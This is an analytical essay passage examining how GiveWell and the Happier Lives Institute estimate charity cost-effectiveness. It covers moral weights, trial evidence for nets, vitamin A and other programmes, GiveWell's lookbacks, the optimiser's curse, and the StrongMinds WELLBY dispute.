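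On the weights in the Nigerian example, a programme whose only benefit was preventing deaths of young children would have had to prevent each one for about $4,400 to reach a bar of 8. To reach 6, it can spend about $5,900 per death. A programme that just reaches 6 is only 1.5 to 2 times as good as GiveDirectly's cash programme, so GiveWell can no longer say, as it could when it re-rated that programme in 2024, that everything it funds is at least twice as good. In 2025 GiveWell paid $4.6 million for pilots of variations on GiveDirectly's programme that might reach 6 themselves.

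### Weighing deaths against income

The 116 units for averting a young child's death are a moral weight, GiveWell's term for the value it assigns to an outcome. GiveWell (2025) gives 84 units for averting the death of a newborn, 134 for a child aged five to nine, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. The 116 is an average over the ages at which malaria kills young children. Sparing someone a lifetime with clubfoot, a deformity that causes pain and difficulty in walking, counts for 30. By these weights, correcting clubfoot in five children (150 units) counts for more than saving one young child from malaria, a ranking many people would reject.

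Early in 2019, GiveWell gave averting a child's death a weight of 48 and an adult's 85, based mainly on its staff's personal values. It then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash* estimated from their answers that averting a young child's death was worth $38,000 to $115,000, compared with $14,000 under GiveWell's earlier weights. Respondents also valued young children above adults, while GiveWell's staff had done the opposite. GiveWell then set both weights to 100, and surveyed about 70 of its largest donors to determine finer differences by age.

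These choices strongly affect where the money goes. If GiveWell still used 48 for a child, the young children's lives in the Nigerian example would score about 2.5 times the benchmark instead of 6, although the cost per life saved would be the same. GiveWell also says that doubling the value it assigns to consumption could bring some income programmes above its funding bar. It funds few of them now, and livelihoods received 3% of the money it directed in 2025.

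GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory, a product of "ad hoc projects and practical adjustments", and its *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) says the weights are not the only reasonable standard. The usual defence is that funders can't avoid the trade-off between health and income. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* argues that anyone who divides a limited budget between the two is already putting a value on each, usually without writing it down. That is a good reason to have weights and publish them, but not a reason to prefer 116 to 48.

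### The headline totals

In the best-known estimate, GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 lives, or one for every $4,300. This total is partly a forecast, because some of that money pays for work that had not yet happened. The implied lives in the table above add up to about 357,000, within about 5% of GiveWell's total. The agreement confirms only that GiveWell reached its total by multiplying the number of nets, courses and supplements by its model's assumptions.

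GiveWell has not calculated the effect of individual grants from before 2020, so it assumes that money from 2009 to 2019 did as much good per dollar as money in 2021. It treats donations the same way when it can't match them to a particular campaign. GiveWell considers the assumption about early grants conservative because it thinks the best opportunities have become scarcer. It does not revise the estimate for an old grant when the model changes, although it has begun to review some past grants.

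A total of this kind can also count one child more than once. If malaria medicine saves a child in one rainy season and again in the next, the model would record two lives. A research team examined this for GiveWell, and its *GHD Impact Update* (2024) reports a possible overstatement of about 10%. That would be 34,000 lives if it applied to the whole total.

In an earlier version of the same calculation, GiveWell estimated 159,000 lives saved by $748 million in grants from 2009 to 2021. Adding three more years of grants nearly doubled the money and slightly more than doubled the estimated number of lives saved.

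In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* that the movement had saved 200,000 lives. He began with the Against Malaria Foundation's own claim of 185,000 deaths prevented, which he found credible because of GiveWell's evaluation. He then added an estimate for Malaria Consortium, which runs the seasonal medicine programme, using GiveWell's cost of $5,000 per death prevented and donations of about $100 million a year. One year of those donations brings the total to 205,000, and he had several years in mind, so his rounding was cautious. He also checked the total against the fall in malaria deaths between 2000 and 2015, but most of the movement's money came after 2015.

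In March 2026 William MacAskill said that donors had raised over $2 billion for the most effective global health charities since 2015, saving "over 300,000 lives". He gave no calculation of his own. The number is consistent with GiveWell's total, allowing for the different dates and a wider set of charities, and probably comes from that total or from similar estimates.

None of the three estimates is an independent check on the others. Alexander took his starting figure of 185,000 from a charity, but he relied on GiveWell to judge that figure and to supply the rest. If GiveWell's death rates are too high or its deductions for displacement are too small, its own total is too high, and the other two lose most of their support.

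Dividing the $427 million that GiveWell directed in 2025 by the 86,000 lives it expects to save gives $4,965 per life. This figure is suitable only for rough comparisons of scale, because the $427 million covers all of GiveWell's grants, while GiveWell counts lives saved only for grants with reduced mortality as a primary outcome.

The total includes iron supplements to reduce anaemia (7% of the money), research and planning (5%), livelihoods (3%) and family planning (2%). If the count of lives saved excludes all of these, removing their funding lowers the cost to about $4,100 per life. The remaining money still includes trials filed under other headings, which GiveWell funds mainly to learn whether a programme works, such as a $7.1 million study of malaria medicine in Malawi.

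## What trials and follow-up checks say about those estimates

Randomised trials can supply only one input to GiveWell's formula, the effect of a programme on the people who receive it. The death rate, the cost and the share of people who would have been protected anyway come from other sources. The estimate for a programme can therefore be badly wrong even when its trials are excellent, as GiveWell discovered with vitamin A in Nigeria.

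### Nets and vitamin A

Very few aid programmes have trials large enough to count deaths. Nets and vitamin A both do.

For nets, GiveWell relies on a review of 23 trials that Joanna Pryce and colleagues published in 2018 through Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence. In most of the trials, researchers randomly chose which villages or areas got nets. Five trials, with about 200,000 participants, compared treated nets with no nets and recorded child deaths from all causes. Nets reduced deaths by 17%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that chance leaves plausible) of 11% to 23%. This is equivalent to preventing 5.6 deaths a year per 1,000 children. GiveWell estimates that nets in Nigeria prevent about four per 1,000, a lower figure than in the trials, as expected because fewer children die now.

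Most of these trials date from before 2000, and mosquitoes have since become resistant to the insecticide. GiveWell's deduction for resistance depends on tests in which researchers expose mosquitoes to the insecticide and count how many die. In many countries the results range from 0% to 100%. GiveWell used to average them without further scrutiny, and now lists this among its mistakes. Researchers can't ethically repeat the original trials, because the control villages would have to go without nets, so newer trials mostly compare one kind of net with another.

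In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell found a partial substitute for a trial, because mosquito-net campaigns there reach different provinces at different times. It compared children born in the year after a campaign with children born just before one. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that under-five mortality was 1.3 percentage points (16%) lower among those born after a campaign. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so it includes zero, although a joint test of all the groups born after a campaign was statistically significant. The central estimate is roughly in line with GiveWell's model, which had implied a reduction of at most about 14%.

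GiveWell's more public descriptions make stronger claims than the footnote, which is more reliable. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* states without qualification that nets "significantly reduce child deaths", and GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* puts the reduction in the risk of death at around a quarter. An outside researcher has rerun the analysis, and GiveWell was reviewing the results when it announced the grant.

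The same survey data showed that the protection fades quickly. Just after a campaign, more than 80% of babies under one slept under a net. Two years later about half did, and after three years about 20% did.

Eleven large trials, most of them from the 1980s and 1990s, were designed to measure vitamin A's effect on deaths. GiveWell's *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs* gives a pooled reduction of 19% in deaths between six months and five years of age. One trial, DEVTA, had a different result from the rest. It covered about a million children in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh from 1999 to 2004 and found a 4% reduction, with a range from 11% fewer deaths to 3% more. DEVTA was larger than all the other trials combined, so the average depends heavily on how much weight it gets. SoGive's *Helen Keller International* cites a Cochrane range of 12% to 24%. The low figure comes from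 weighting trials mostly by size, and the high one from weighting them more equally.

GiveWell gives DEVTA limited weight. The trial reported that 86% of children got their capsules, but the researchers measured this among children who were easy to reach. Stephan Guyenet, who researches vitamin A at GiveWell, concedes that poor coverage can't explain the whole gap between 4% and 19%, and argues that one trial in one place doesn't cancel ten others. That is fair, but the dispute matters less now because GiveWell has lowered its own estimate. Children today get less measles and are less often deficient, and GiveWell's programmes give capsules every six months, although the protection lasts about four. After adjusting for all this, GiveWell assumes that vitamin A cuts child deaths by 1% to 11% in the places it funds today, with a median of 4%, the same as DEVTA's figure.

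The programme can still be cost-effective because it costs only $1 to $2 per child a year. If one child in 100 dies each year, a 4% reduction saves one child in 2,500, at a cost of $2,500 to $5,000. But an effect this small is very hard to confirm. GiveWell has looked into a new trial and found only a few places where it would need fewer than a million children. Those tend to be places where GiveWell already pays for capsules, and it won't withdraw them to create a control group.

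Two statisticians, Rafe Meager and Witold Więcek, found signs that researchers had left disappointing vitamin A trials unpublished, and correcting for this halved the estimated effect. GiveWell responded by keeping only the 11 big mortality trials and asking two veterans of the field whether any others had gone unpublished. Both said no, and I find no strong reason to doubt them, because a trial of that size would be hard to hide.

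### Vaccination incentives and clean water

New Incentives pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to bring babies in for their vaccines. IDinsight tested the programme in three states between 2017 and 2020, randomly choosing which clinics would offer the money. Vaccination rates rose by roughly 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the vaccine. The trial did not measure deaths, so GiveWell estimates lives saved by multiplying the increase in vaccinations by estimates of how many unvaccinated children die and how well vaccines work in Nigeria. It lowers its estimate of how well vaccines work by about 14% in case clinics store them badly, an adjustment that GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) calls "very speculative".

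Vaccination also rose substantially at the clinics that offered no money. If coverage was already rising, some of the vaccinations credited to the programme would have happened a little later without it. GiveWell had allowed for a rise of about 1.5 percentage points a year, but some surveys suggest 5 points in several states.

The evidence on water is weaker. Trials of chlorine and filters usually measured diarrhoea, and each recorded only a handful of deaths. In *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, Kremer, Luby and colleagues tried to solve this by asking the original researchers for any mortality data they had. One of the team explains in a 2023 blog post of the same title that they identified 53 trials and could use 15, with about 25,000 children. Water treatment cut the odds of death by 30%, with an interval from 7% to 51%. The team expected a smaller reduction, 23%, in a new study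 because results varied between places.

That effect is surprisingly large, more than a fall in diarrhoea alone would produce. Researchers may have been more likely to keep and share favourable death counts, and a few deaths either way could change a small trial's result. In *Evaluation 1 of "Water Treatment and Child Mortality"*, Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024) had major concerns about how the team conducted and reported the analysis, which they said fell short of transparency standards for systematic reviews. GiveWell's *Water Quality Interventions* uses a lower figure of about 14%, partly because GiveWell left out a Kenyan trial whose effect it thought implausibly large. Leaving it out is sensible but subjective, and GiveWell doesn't regard the remaining evidence as strong.

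### Deworming and cash

The case for deworming started with an experiment by Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer in western Kenya, published in 2004. A charity treated pupils at 75 schools, with more than 30,000 children, in three waves, so that schools still waiting could serve as a comparison. Absence fell by about a quarter, though test scores did not improve. The charity assigned schools to waves from an alphabetical list, which is close to random but not truly random.

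In 2015 Alexander Aiken, Calum Davey and colleagues reanalysed the data. After correcting coding errors, they no longer found support for the reported benefits to schools three to six kilometres away. They still found better attendance at treated schools, but the strength of the evidence depended on how they combined the two years of data. Miguel and Kremer replied that splitting the data by year had reduced statistical power. In a 2021 follow-up, their team found that people who had received two or three extra years of deworming as children earned 13% more per hour 20 years later.

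GiveWell never took at face value the estimate that cheap deworming pills raise adult earnings by 13%. It multiplied the effect by 0.13 to allow for the chance that it wouldn't replicate, and deworming still scored well. In August 2022 GiveWell removed its deworming charities from its top list, which it now reserved for programmes with a high likelihood of substantial impact. It remained willing to fund deworming for its small chance of a very large benefit.

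The most striking recent result is for cash transfers. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues studied an experiment in which GiveDirectly made one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages in Kenya. Using a census of over 100,000 births, they found that the payments cut infant deaths by 48%. The benefit was concentrated among families who were paid around the time of a birth and lived near good medical care, so it may not carry over to places without hospitals.

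Even if the result is right, cash is not a cheap way to save lives. If 40 of every 1,000 babies would otherwise die, and every $1,000 payment goes to a pregnant woman, a 48% cut saves 19 babies for $1 million. That is about $52,000 each, around ten times GiveWell's figure for nets. Each family also gets $1,000 to spend, which is the programme's main purpose.

### What GiveWell found when it went back

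In 2025, 18 years after it was founded, GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it believes two or three years later. A staff member, replying to a reader's question under GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), said GiveWell had never before formally evaluated its past grants. The table gives cost-effectiveness as multiples of the cash benchmark.

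| Grant | Predicted | Revised | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, Nigeria ($17 million) | 11x; 4,300 deaths averted | 25x; 7,900 deaths averted | Cost per child fell by half |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A, Nigeria ($5.5 million spent) | 24x; 2,200 deaths averted | 2x to 11x by state; 450 deaths averted | Less deficiency, and more children covered anyway |
| Water dispensers, three countries ($65 million) | 7x; 9,000 deaths averted | 5x; 7,600 deaths averted, before a worse survey | Fewer people used the chlorine |
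| Against Malaria Foundation, nets, DRC | – | About as expected, or slightly better | – |
| Results for Development, pneumonia drugs, Tanzania | – | About as expected | – |

GiveWell's revised death figures are model estimates based on newer inputs, not counts. New Incentives' records show about 910,000 children enrolled, where GiveWell had expected 440,000 for the same money, so each child cost less to enroll than expected. But GiveWell also raised its estimate of the death rate among unvaccinated children from 4.4% to 6.1%, partly because it made a bigger allowance for indirect deaths, which it says it based on limited data. GiveWell had also made 21 forecasts about the grant, and 8 were right.

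In the first version of this lookback, GiveWell wrongly stated that all $120 million granted to New Incentives would avert about 27,000 deaths. It noticed the error twelve days after publication and later corrected the figure to 45,000.

Helen Keller Intl delivered about 11 million vitamin A supplements in Nigeria, roughly what it had promised, but GiveWell's assumptions about the children were wrong. GiveWell had assumed that 25% were deficient in vitamin A, and now puts the rate at 10% to 18% in the states concerned. It had also assumed that only 5% would get capsules without the charity, a guess it had applied in every country, and now puts that share at about 45%. On the revised figures, the grant cost about $12,200 for each death averted, compared with $2,500 on the original assumptions. Even the new deficiency rate is uncertain, because the 2021 survey behind it found 54% of children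 deficient by one biological marker and 1.2% by another.

The water dispensers had a different problem, which was that fewer people used them than first reported. The dispensers stand beside wells, and people turn a valve to add chlorine to their containers. The charity, Evidence Action, reported that 56% of people were using them in 2023, close to the 55% that GiveWell had projected. Then a separate study in Kenya found much lower use. Evidence Action checked 69 villages and concluded that about 40% fewer people in Kenya used the dispensers than its monitoring had shown. GiveWell's *Lookback* on the programme lowered the estimated total number of users from 4.7 million to 3.7 million.

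GiveWell then spent about $926,000 on independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, according to its *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action — Chlorine Coverage Surveys*. The surveys suggested about 2 million users across the two countries, where the charity's monitoring had suggested 5 million. If deaths averted fall in proportion, the 7,600 in the table becomes about 4,100. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* attributes the gap to five or six separate problems, including a test that required the charity's own staff to match water samples to a colour wheel by eye. GiveWell did not renew the funding. Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and cutting it to 55% of its current reach in Uganda.

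This case should worry donors more than the vitamin A one, because routine monitoring matched the forecast almost to the percentage point and both were wrong. GiveWell's recent water grants all include outside surveys.

GiveWell hired a Congolese firm to interview people about nets in five provinces, favouring places where campaigns had run into trouble. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports that staff heard about fraud, favouritism and nets turned into log rafts, but judged the problems no worse than the model already assumed. The Tanzanian grant helped the government keep amoxicillin in stock, and the share of clinics with the drug rose from about 50% to 90%. Availability of medicines outside the programme improved more slowly, which suggests that the grant helped but doesn't show how much.

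GiveWell's public list of mistakes also includes an error that would not show up in a lookback at a single programme. In places where another programme hands out the antibiotic azithromycin, GiveWell may have overestimated the benefit of vitamin A supplementation by about 20%, because the two programmes may be preventing some of the same deaths.

The team behind the lookbacks is now trying to measure deaths more directly. Alex Cohen, who leads the team, said in June 2026 that it was looking for an effect on mortality or disease where New Incentives works. In September, GiveWell (2026) discussed the team's plans for better data and its experiments with AI in a podcast episode, *Pressure-Testing Our Research as GiveWell Grows*. Staff already use language models to look for flaws in GiveWell's reasoning, and used one to help with the Congolese mortality analysis.

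For now, the directly measured parts of each estimate look like this:

| Programme | Measured in trials | Measured in follow-up | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | Child deaths, malaria cases | Net use; child deaths in DRC, imprecisely | Malaria deaths today, loss from resistance |
| Vitamin A | Child deaths | Capsules delivered | Effect at today's levels of deficiency and disease |
| Vaccination incentives | Vaccination rates | Enrolment, cost | Deaths prevented |
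| Water treatment | Diarrhoea, a small number of deaths | Use of chlorine | Most of the effect on deaths |
| Deworming | School attendance, adult earnings | Pupils treated | Earnings gains outside the Kenyan sample |
| Cash | Spending, infant deaths in one area | Payments received | Infant deaths elsewhere |

What other funders would have done is an inference in every row.

### The optimiser's curse

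Unbiased estimates become overestimates, on average, once someone selects the highest, an effect called the optimiser's curse. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten programmes, each worth 8 times the benchmark. The funder can't see this and has only an estimate for each, which is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 14, so a funder who picks that programme will be disappointed. If the funder instead backs every programme with an estimate above 10, about three will qualify, and their estimates will average 12.6 even though each programme is still worth 8.

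The curse favours programmes about which little is known, because they have the largest errors. The standard correction pulls each estimate towards what is typical for programmes of its kind:

corrected estimate = typical value + w × (estimate − typical value)

The weight w is the variance of true values between programmes, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Suppose true values average 8, with a standard deviation of 3. If a programme scores 18 and the error has a standard deviation of 4, w is 9 ÷ (9 + 16), or 0.36, and the corrected score is 11.6. If the error's standard deviation is only 1, w is 0.9 and the score falls only to 17. In practice, nobody knows the typical value or the size of the errors.

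Noah Haber, who studies research methods, made this point in "GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem", an entry to GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work. Haber argued that a funder who compares a single best estimate with a fixed bar will systematically choose programmes whose value it has overestimated. He proposed estimating the full range of uncertainty and funding a programme only if a cautious figure from the lower part of that range clears the bar. The essay shared first prize with a critique of GiveWell's water estimate by Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present.

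GiveWell accepted much of the diagnosis but did not adopt the rule. A cautious cut-off can reject a programme that would do more good on average, and the cut-off itself is arbitrary. GiveWell prefers to discount doubtful inputs one at a time, as it did with deworming, and to check results against evidence from outside the model. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Research Strategy”* points to a write-up of this approach, which also covers sensitivity checks. The approach is reasonable if staff spot the doubtful inputs, but they missed the 5% guess for vitamin A coverage for years. A formal range around that guess might have drawn attention to it sooner.

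The risk has probably grown as GiveWell has moved from rating whole charities to choosing individual countries and states, since local data are noisier and there are more estimates to choose from. GiveWell's lookback on vitamin A lists the optimiser's curse as something to investigate. Its *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* gives estimates for the chosen locations that range from 7 to 79 times the benchmark. Vitamin A scored about 9 in 2017 and 25 in a 2025 grant, even though GiveWell now assumes a much smaller effect than the trials found. Better targeting could explain the rise, but so could choosing places where errors happened to inflate the estimates.

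If the curse were severe, lookbacks should mostly show disappointments. Among the five in the table, two estimates fell, one rose and two stayed about the same. That is mildly reassuring, but five is very few, and GiveWell picked the first ones partly for their size and importance. Lookbacks also can't show whether GiveWell underestimated programmes it turned down, because it doesn't review those. It nearly turned down New Incentives, which proved more than twice as good as predicted. Cohen recalls that the programme's original estimate was close to the funding bar.

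### Hoffman's charge that the figures mislead donors

In a 2019 post called "A Drowning Child Is Hard to Find", former GiveWell employee Ben Hoffman argued more broadly that either the Gates Foundation and Good Ventures are withholding money while millions of people die, or the claim that a few thousand dollars saves a life is wildly exaggerated. *Money Can’t Buy the Smile on a Child’s Face*, an essay that largely endorses Hoffman's criticism, adds that GiveWell once advised Good Ventures not to completely fill the funding gaps of GiveWell's top charities. The essay takes this as a sign that insiders didn't believe their own numbers. It also asks why nobody ran a thorough study in one country to test the estimates.

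The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that cheap opportunities exist but run out. GiveWell's cost per life applies to the next few hundred million dollars, spent where malaria is worst and nets are missing. It doesn't imply that malaria could be ended at that price, and a commenter on the essay points out that no sum of money could end it now. Nets roughly halve a child's risk, so a great many children would still die even if every bed had one. Holding money back doesn't prove that Good Ventures disbelieved the estimate, because it had other causes to fund and GiveWell worried that smaller donors would stop giving if one foundation paid for everything. Good Ventures has since funded nets on a large scale, with Coefficient Giving supplying $212 million of the $276 million for the DRC.

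Hoffman's supporters have a stronger case about the missing study. The Congolese analysis is the kind of check they wanted, and GiveWell did it only in 2026, although Cohen says the data and method were available earlier. The obstacle was staff time, but a group that had directed well over a billion dollars could have hired the staff sooner.

The complaint about how donors read the figure also has some merit. A person who gives $50 for vitamin A may just free $50 of GiveWell's own money for nets, so GiveWell publishes the effect of its grants and declines to estimate the effect of a single donation. Few donors will notice the distinction when they see a cost per life beside a donate button. GiveWell rounds that cost to the next $500 to avoid implying too much precision, but the revision to the estimate for the Nigerian vitamin A grant was nearly $10,000 per life.

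## Happiness and life satisfaction as a measure of success

Some effective altruists try to compare benefits as different as treating one woman's depression and doubling another's income, which can't be done by counting deaths averted. They ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, then rank charities by how many points of life satisfaction each adds per dollar. The method has led to a long public dispute about one charity, StrongMinds, and very little of the movement's money has been allocated this way.

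### From a survey answer to a WELLBY

The best-known national happiness rankings use a question called the Cantril ladder. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder with steps numbered 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst, and to say which step they are on. In a similar question, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, also from 0 to 10.

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point on such a scale for one person for one year. Someone who rises from 6 to 7 and stays there for two years gains 2 WELLBYs. *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, gives some idea of how large a point is. In rich countries, people with depression score about 1.3 points lower and unemployed people about 0.5 lower, while a doubling of income is associated with a rise of only 0.2.

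DALYs measure only health, so poverty or loneliness counts only if it makes someone ill. WELLBYs include anything that changes how people rate their lives. Their drawbacks are that two people may use the scale differently, that young children can't answer reliably, and that a rise from 3 to 4 counts the same as one from 8 to 9. WELLBYs also require an assumption about which score is no better than being dead, whereas DALYs already include a value for death.

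StrongMinds treats depression in Uganda and Zambia. Five to ten people, mostly women, meet for 90 minutes at a time with a facilitator who has had a few weeks' training. The Happier Lives Institute, a British research group that the philosopher Michael Plant founded in 2019, estimated the benefit in WELLBYs. GiveWell later set out the institute's 2022 calculation step by step:

1. Just after therapy, depression scores are 0.8 standard deviations better than they would have been. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.)
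2. The benefit fades over several years, adding up to about 2.1 years at full strength, or 1.7 standard-deviation-years.
3. Each of the other 4.9 people in the household gains 53% as much, which multiplies the total by 3.6, to 6.1.
4. One standard deviation of life satisfaction is 2.17 points, so the household gains 13.2 WELLBYs.
5. Treating one person costs $170, so $1,000 buys 77 WELLBYs.

More than two-thirds of this benefit goes to people who never attended a session. The fourth step also assumes that a one-standard-deviation improvement in depression raises life satisfaction by one standard deviation, because therapy trials rarely measure life satisfaction directly.

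### Cash makes people somewhat happier

McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen pooled 45 studies of cash transfers in Africa, Latin America and Asia, with 116,999 participants. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of research on cash and mental health, reports that they found cash raised wellbeing by 0.13 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. The wellbeing gain is roughly a quarter of a point on the ladder. Transfers that were larger relative to family income had larger effects.

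A large experiment found similar results. *Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) followed 3,365 very poor households in Malawi, where researchers randomly chose which groups of villages would get a government cash transfer first. After a year's worth of payments, caregivers who received the money were more satisfied with their lives.

The Happier Lives Institute estimates that GiveDirectly's $1,000 grants produce about 7.5 WELLBYs per $1,000, and assumes that the effect lasts eight years. That duration is doubtful. *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda* (Baird, Ozler and colleagues, 2024) cites a Kenyan trial in which a large one-off payment improved wellbeing at first. Researchers who returned later found no lasting effect on any outcome, and lower wellbeing among neighbours who had received nothing.

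### The StrongMinds dispute

Few participants in this dispute doubt that group therapy can relieve depression for a while. Baird and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 studies of therapy delivered by lay people, which found an average benefit of 0.4 standard deviations. Participants disagree about how long the benefit lasts, how much relatives share in it, and whether it also occurs outside a trial.

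The Happier Lives Institute's *Donating money, buying happiness* (2021) estimated that StrongMinds did 12 times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, with a range of 4 to 24, counting only the benefits to recipients. When the institute added household members in early 2022, the multiple fell to 9, because it estimated that relatives gained 86% as much as the recipient from GiveDirectly's cash but 53% as much from StrongMinds' therapy. The institute made StrongMinds its recommended charity that year.

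The 53% came from three small studies of families with a sick or injured child, where parent and child probably affect each other more than usual. In one study, the parents' depression had worsened, but the institute counted this as an improvement. Correcting the error lowered the share to 38%, which would have cut the 77 WELLBYs to about 61.

In late 2022, a writer called Simon published *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet* on the movement's online forum. StrongMinds reported that patients' scores fell by an average of 13 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire, but in one of its own early trials, women in therapy improved by only 4.5 points more than a comparison group. People often seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Some may also have exaggerated their symptoms at the start, hoping for cash or goods. StrongMinds first reported that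 97% to 99% of patients were free of depression after therapy, then revised this to about 85% because the patients' own facilitators had been asking the questions. It had also stopped publishing follow-up data.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, had recommended StrongMinds. Its research director replied that more data was needed but kept the recommendation. Founders Pledge required only that a charity be more cost-effective than cash transfers, and it estimated that StrongMinds was about 6 times as cost-effective. By that estimate, StrongMinds was less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities.

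In GiveWell's own assessment, published in March 2023, Cohen accepted the initial effect of 0.8 standard deviations but took off 20% because patients may tell interviewers what they want to hear, 15% for unpublished trials with disappointing results, and 25% for weaker results outside trials. Together these cut the effect almost in half. He also shortened the duration and lowered the relatives' share to 15%, which was the largest single change. He reduced the points per standard deviation because people whom StrongMinds selects for depression probably have life-satisfaction scores similar to one another's. The benefit fell from 13.2 WELLBYs per person treated to 1.8. At a newer cost of $105 per person, that came to 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, about a quarter of the benefit of spending the same amount on more malaria nets.

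Cohen called these adjustments subjective and gave a range of 3 to 57 WELLBYs per $1,000. He also thought the institute's figure was implausible, since it made therapy for 19 people worth as much as preventing a young child's death from malaria, compared with 137 people on his own figures.

The institute then redid its analysis in *Talking through depression* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2023), using 74 trials instead of 39. It put the relatives' share at 16%, almost the same as Cohen's guess. The current estimate of 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 comes from a further revision, *The wellbeing cost effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (Happier Lives Institute, 2024).

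| Date | Evaluator | Relatives' share | Cost per person | WELLBYs per person | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Multiple of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Institute | Not counted | $170 | – | – | 12 |
| Early 2022 | Institute | 53% | $170 | 13.2 | 77 | 9 |
| March 2023 | GiveWell | 15% | $105 | 1.8 | 17 | 2.3 |
| November 2023 | Institute | 16% | $63 | about 1.9 | 30 | 3.7 |
| November 2024 | Institute | 16% | $45 | 1.8 | 40 | 5.3 |

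The Happier Lives Institute now puts the benefit per person at 1.8 WELLBYs, the same as GiveWell's 2023 estimate and about a seventh of the institute's own earlier figure. The remaining gap between 17 and 40 comes entirely from the cost. The institute's *Appendix to The wellbeing cost effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024) shows the cost per person falling from $170 to $45 across successive versions.

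StrongMinds became cheaper by halving its course to six weeks and training other organisations to deliver it. According to the Happier Lives Institute (2025), partners, mostly government health workers and teachers, now provide 78% of the therapy. The $45 covers only StrongMinds' own spending, so it probably leaves out much of the cost of those workers' time.

### Trials in which the benefit faded

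The most relevant trial of StrongMinds' method gave a disappointing result. Baird and colleagues studied 1,919 teenage girls at risk of depression in the areas around 106 youth clubs in Uganda. They randomly assigned each club to offer a 14-week version of the therapy, the therapy followed by $69 in cash, or neither.

J-PAL's *The Impact of Group-based Therapy and Cash Transfers* reports that a year after therapy, the share of girls with little or no depression was 5.4 percentage points higher than the 18.4% in the comparison group. By the last survey, about two years after therapy, the difference had disappeared. The girls who also got cash did worse than those who got therapy alone. The money arrived just before the Covid-19 lockdowns, and the researchers suspect the girls were frustrated at having to spend it on their families' basic needs.

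The therapy cost about $48 per girl invited. If each of the 5.4 extra girls per 100 who crossed the threshold gained 1.3 points of life satisfaction for two years, the programme produced about 3 WELLBYs per $1,000, less than half the institute's figure for cash. This is a rough lower estimate because it leaves out any benefit to relatives and to girls who improved without crossing the threshold.

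The institute gives this trial 20% of the weight in its estimate. It notes that StrongMinds normally treats adults, that the young mentors who led the groups were inexperienced, and that 44% of the girls attended no sessions. These are good reasons for caution. The institute also discounts the trial because StrongMinds was working through a new partner, but StrongMinds now reaches most of its patients through partners, and a programme that expands this way might well have poor attendance and thin supervision.

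Other trials have had mixed results. According to Baird and colleagues, therapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan still had benefits after seven years, and therapy for young men involved in crime in Liberia reduced antisocial behaviour ten years later. Two peer-led programmes for mothers in South Asia had no effect on depression after three to four years, and a light course of therapy in Kenya had no effect at all. The programmes with lasting effects tended to be intensive. The Liberian men had 24 sessions of three to four hours each, or at least 72 hours in total, whereas six StrongMinds sessions take nine hours in total.

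More recent trials have not settled how long the benefits last. *Mental Health Therapy as a Core Strategy for Increasing Human Capital* found strong effects on mental health and economic outcomes in Ghana, but measured them only two to three months after therapy. *Talk Therapy and Human Capital* (Edmonds, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) found that therapy reduced distress among 1,707 Nepali adolescents but did not improve their school attendance or test performance. StrongMinds has been raising $1 million for a new trial of its own programme, which could do more to settle the dispute than another revision of the models.

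### The ranking in the World Happiness Report

Plant and colleagues collected 24 estimates of cost per WELLBY from four groups of evaluators. Among the 19 they compared most closely, the cost ranged from $9 for Pure Earth, which campaigns against lead in cosmetics in Ghana, to $8,691 for Football Beyond Borders, which mentors British schoolchildren. The five best charities averaged $18 per WELLBY, and seven British ones averaged $2,553, or 142 times as much.

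A large gap is believable, since the same sum pays for far more help in a poor country. But the Happier Lives Institute looked for the most cost-effective programmes in poor countries, while the other evaluators mostly assessed British charities that had asked to be assessed or were convenient to study. The comparison therefore can't show how much better the best charities are than a typical one. It also left out the big general charities, such as Oxfam, because nobody has estimated the effect of their hundreds of programmes.

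The top-ranked charities have some of the weakest evidence. Pure Earth's estimate relies on two observational studies with 947 people in total, and no trials. GiveDirectly, which has several large trials of its programme, ranked thirteenth. The optimiser's curse, in which the highest estimates tend to be too high, would produce this pattern. Pure Earth may still be excellent, since a successful campaign can protect many children cheaply.

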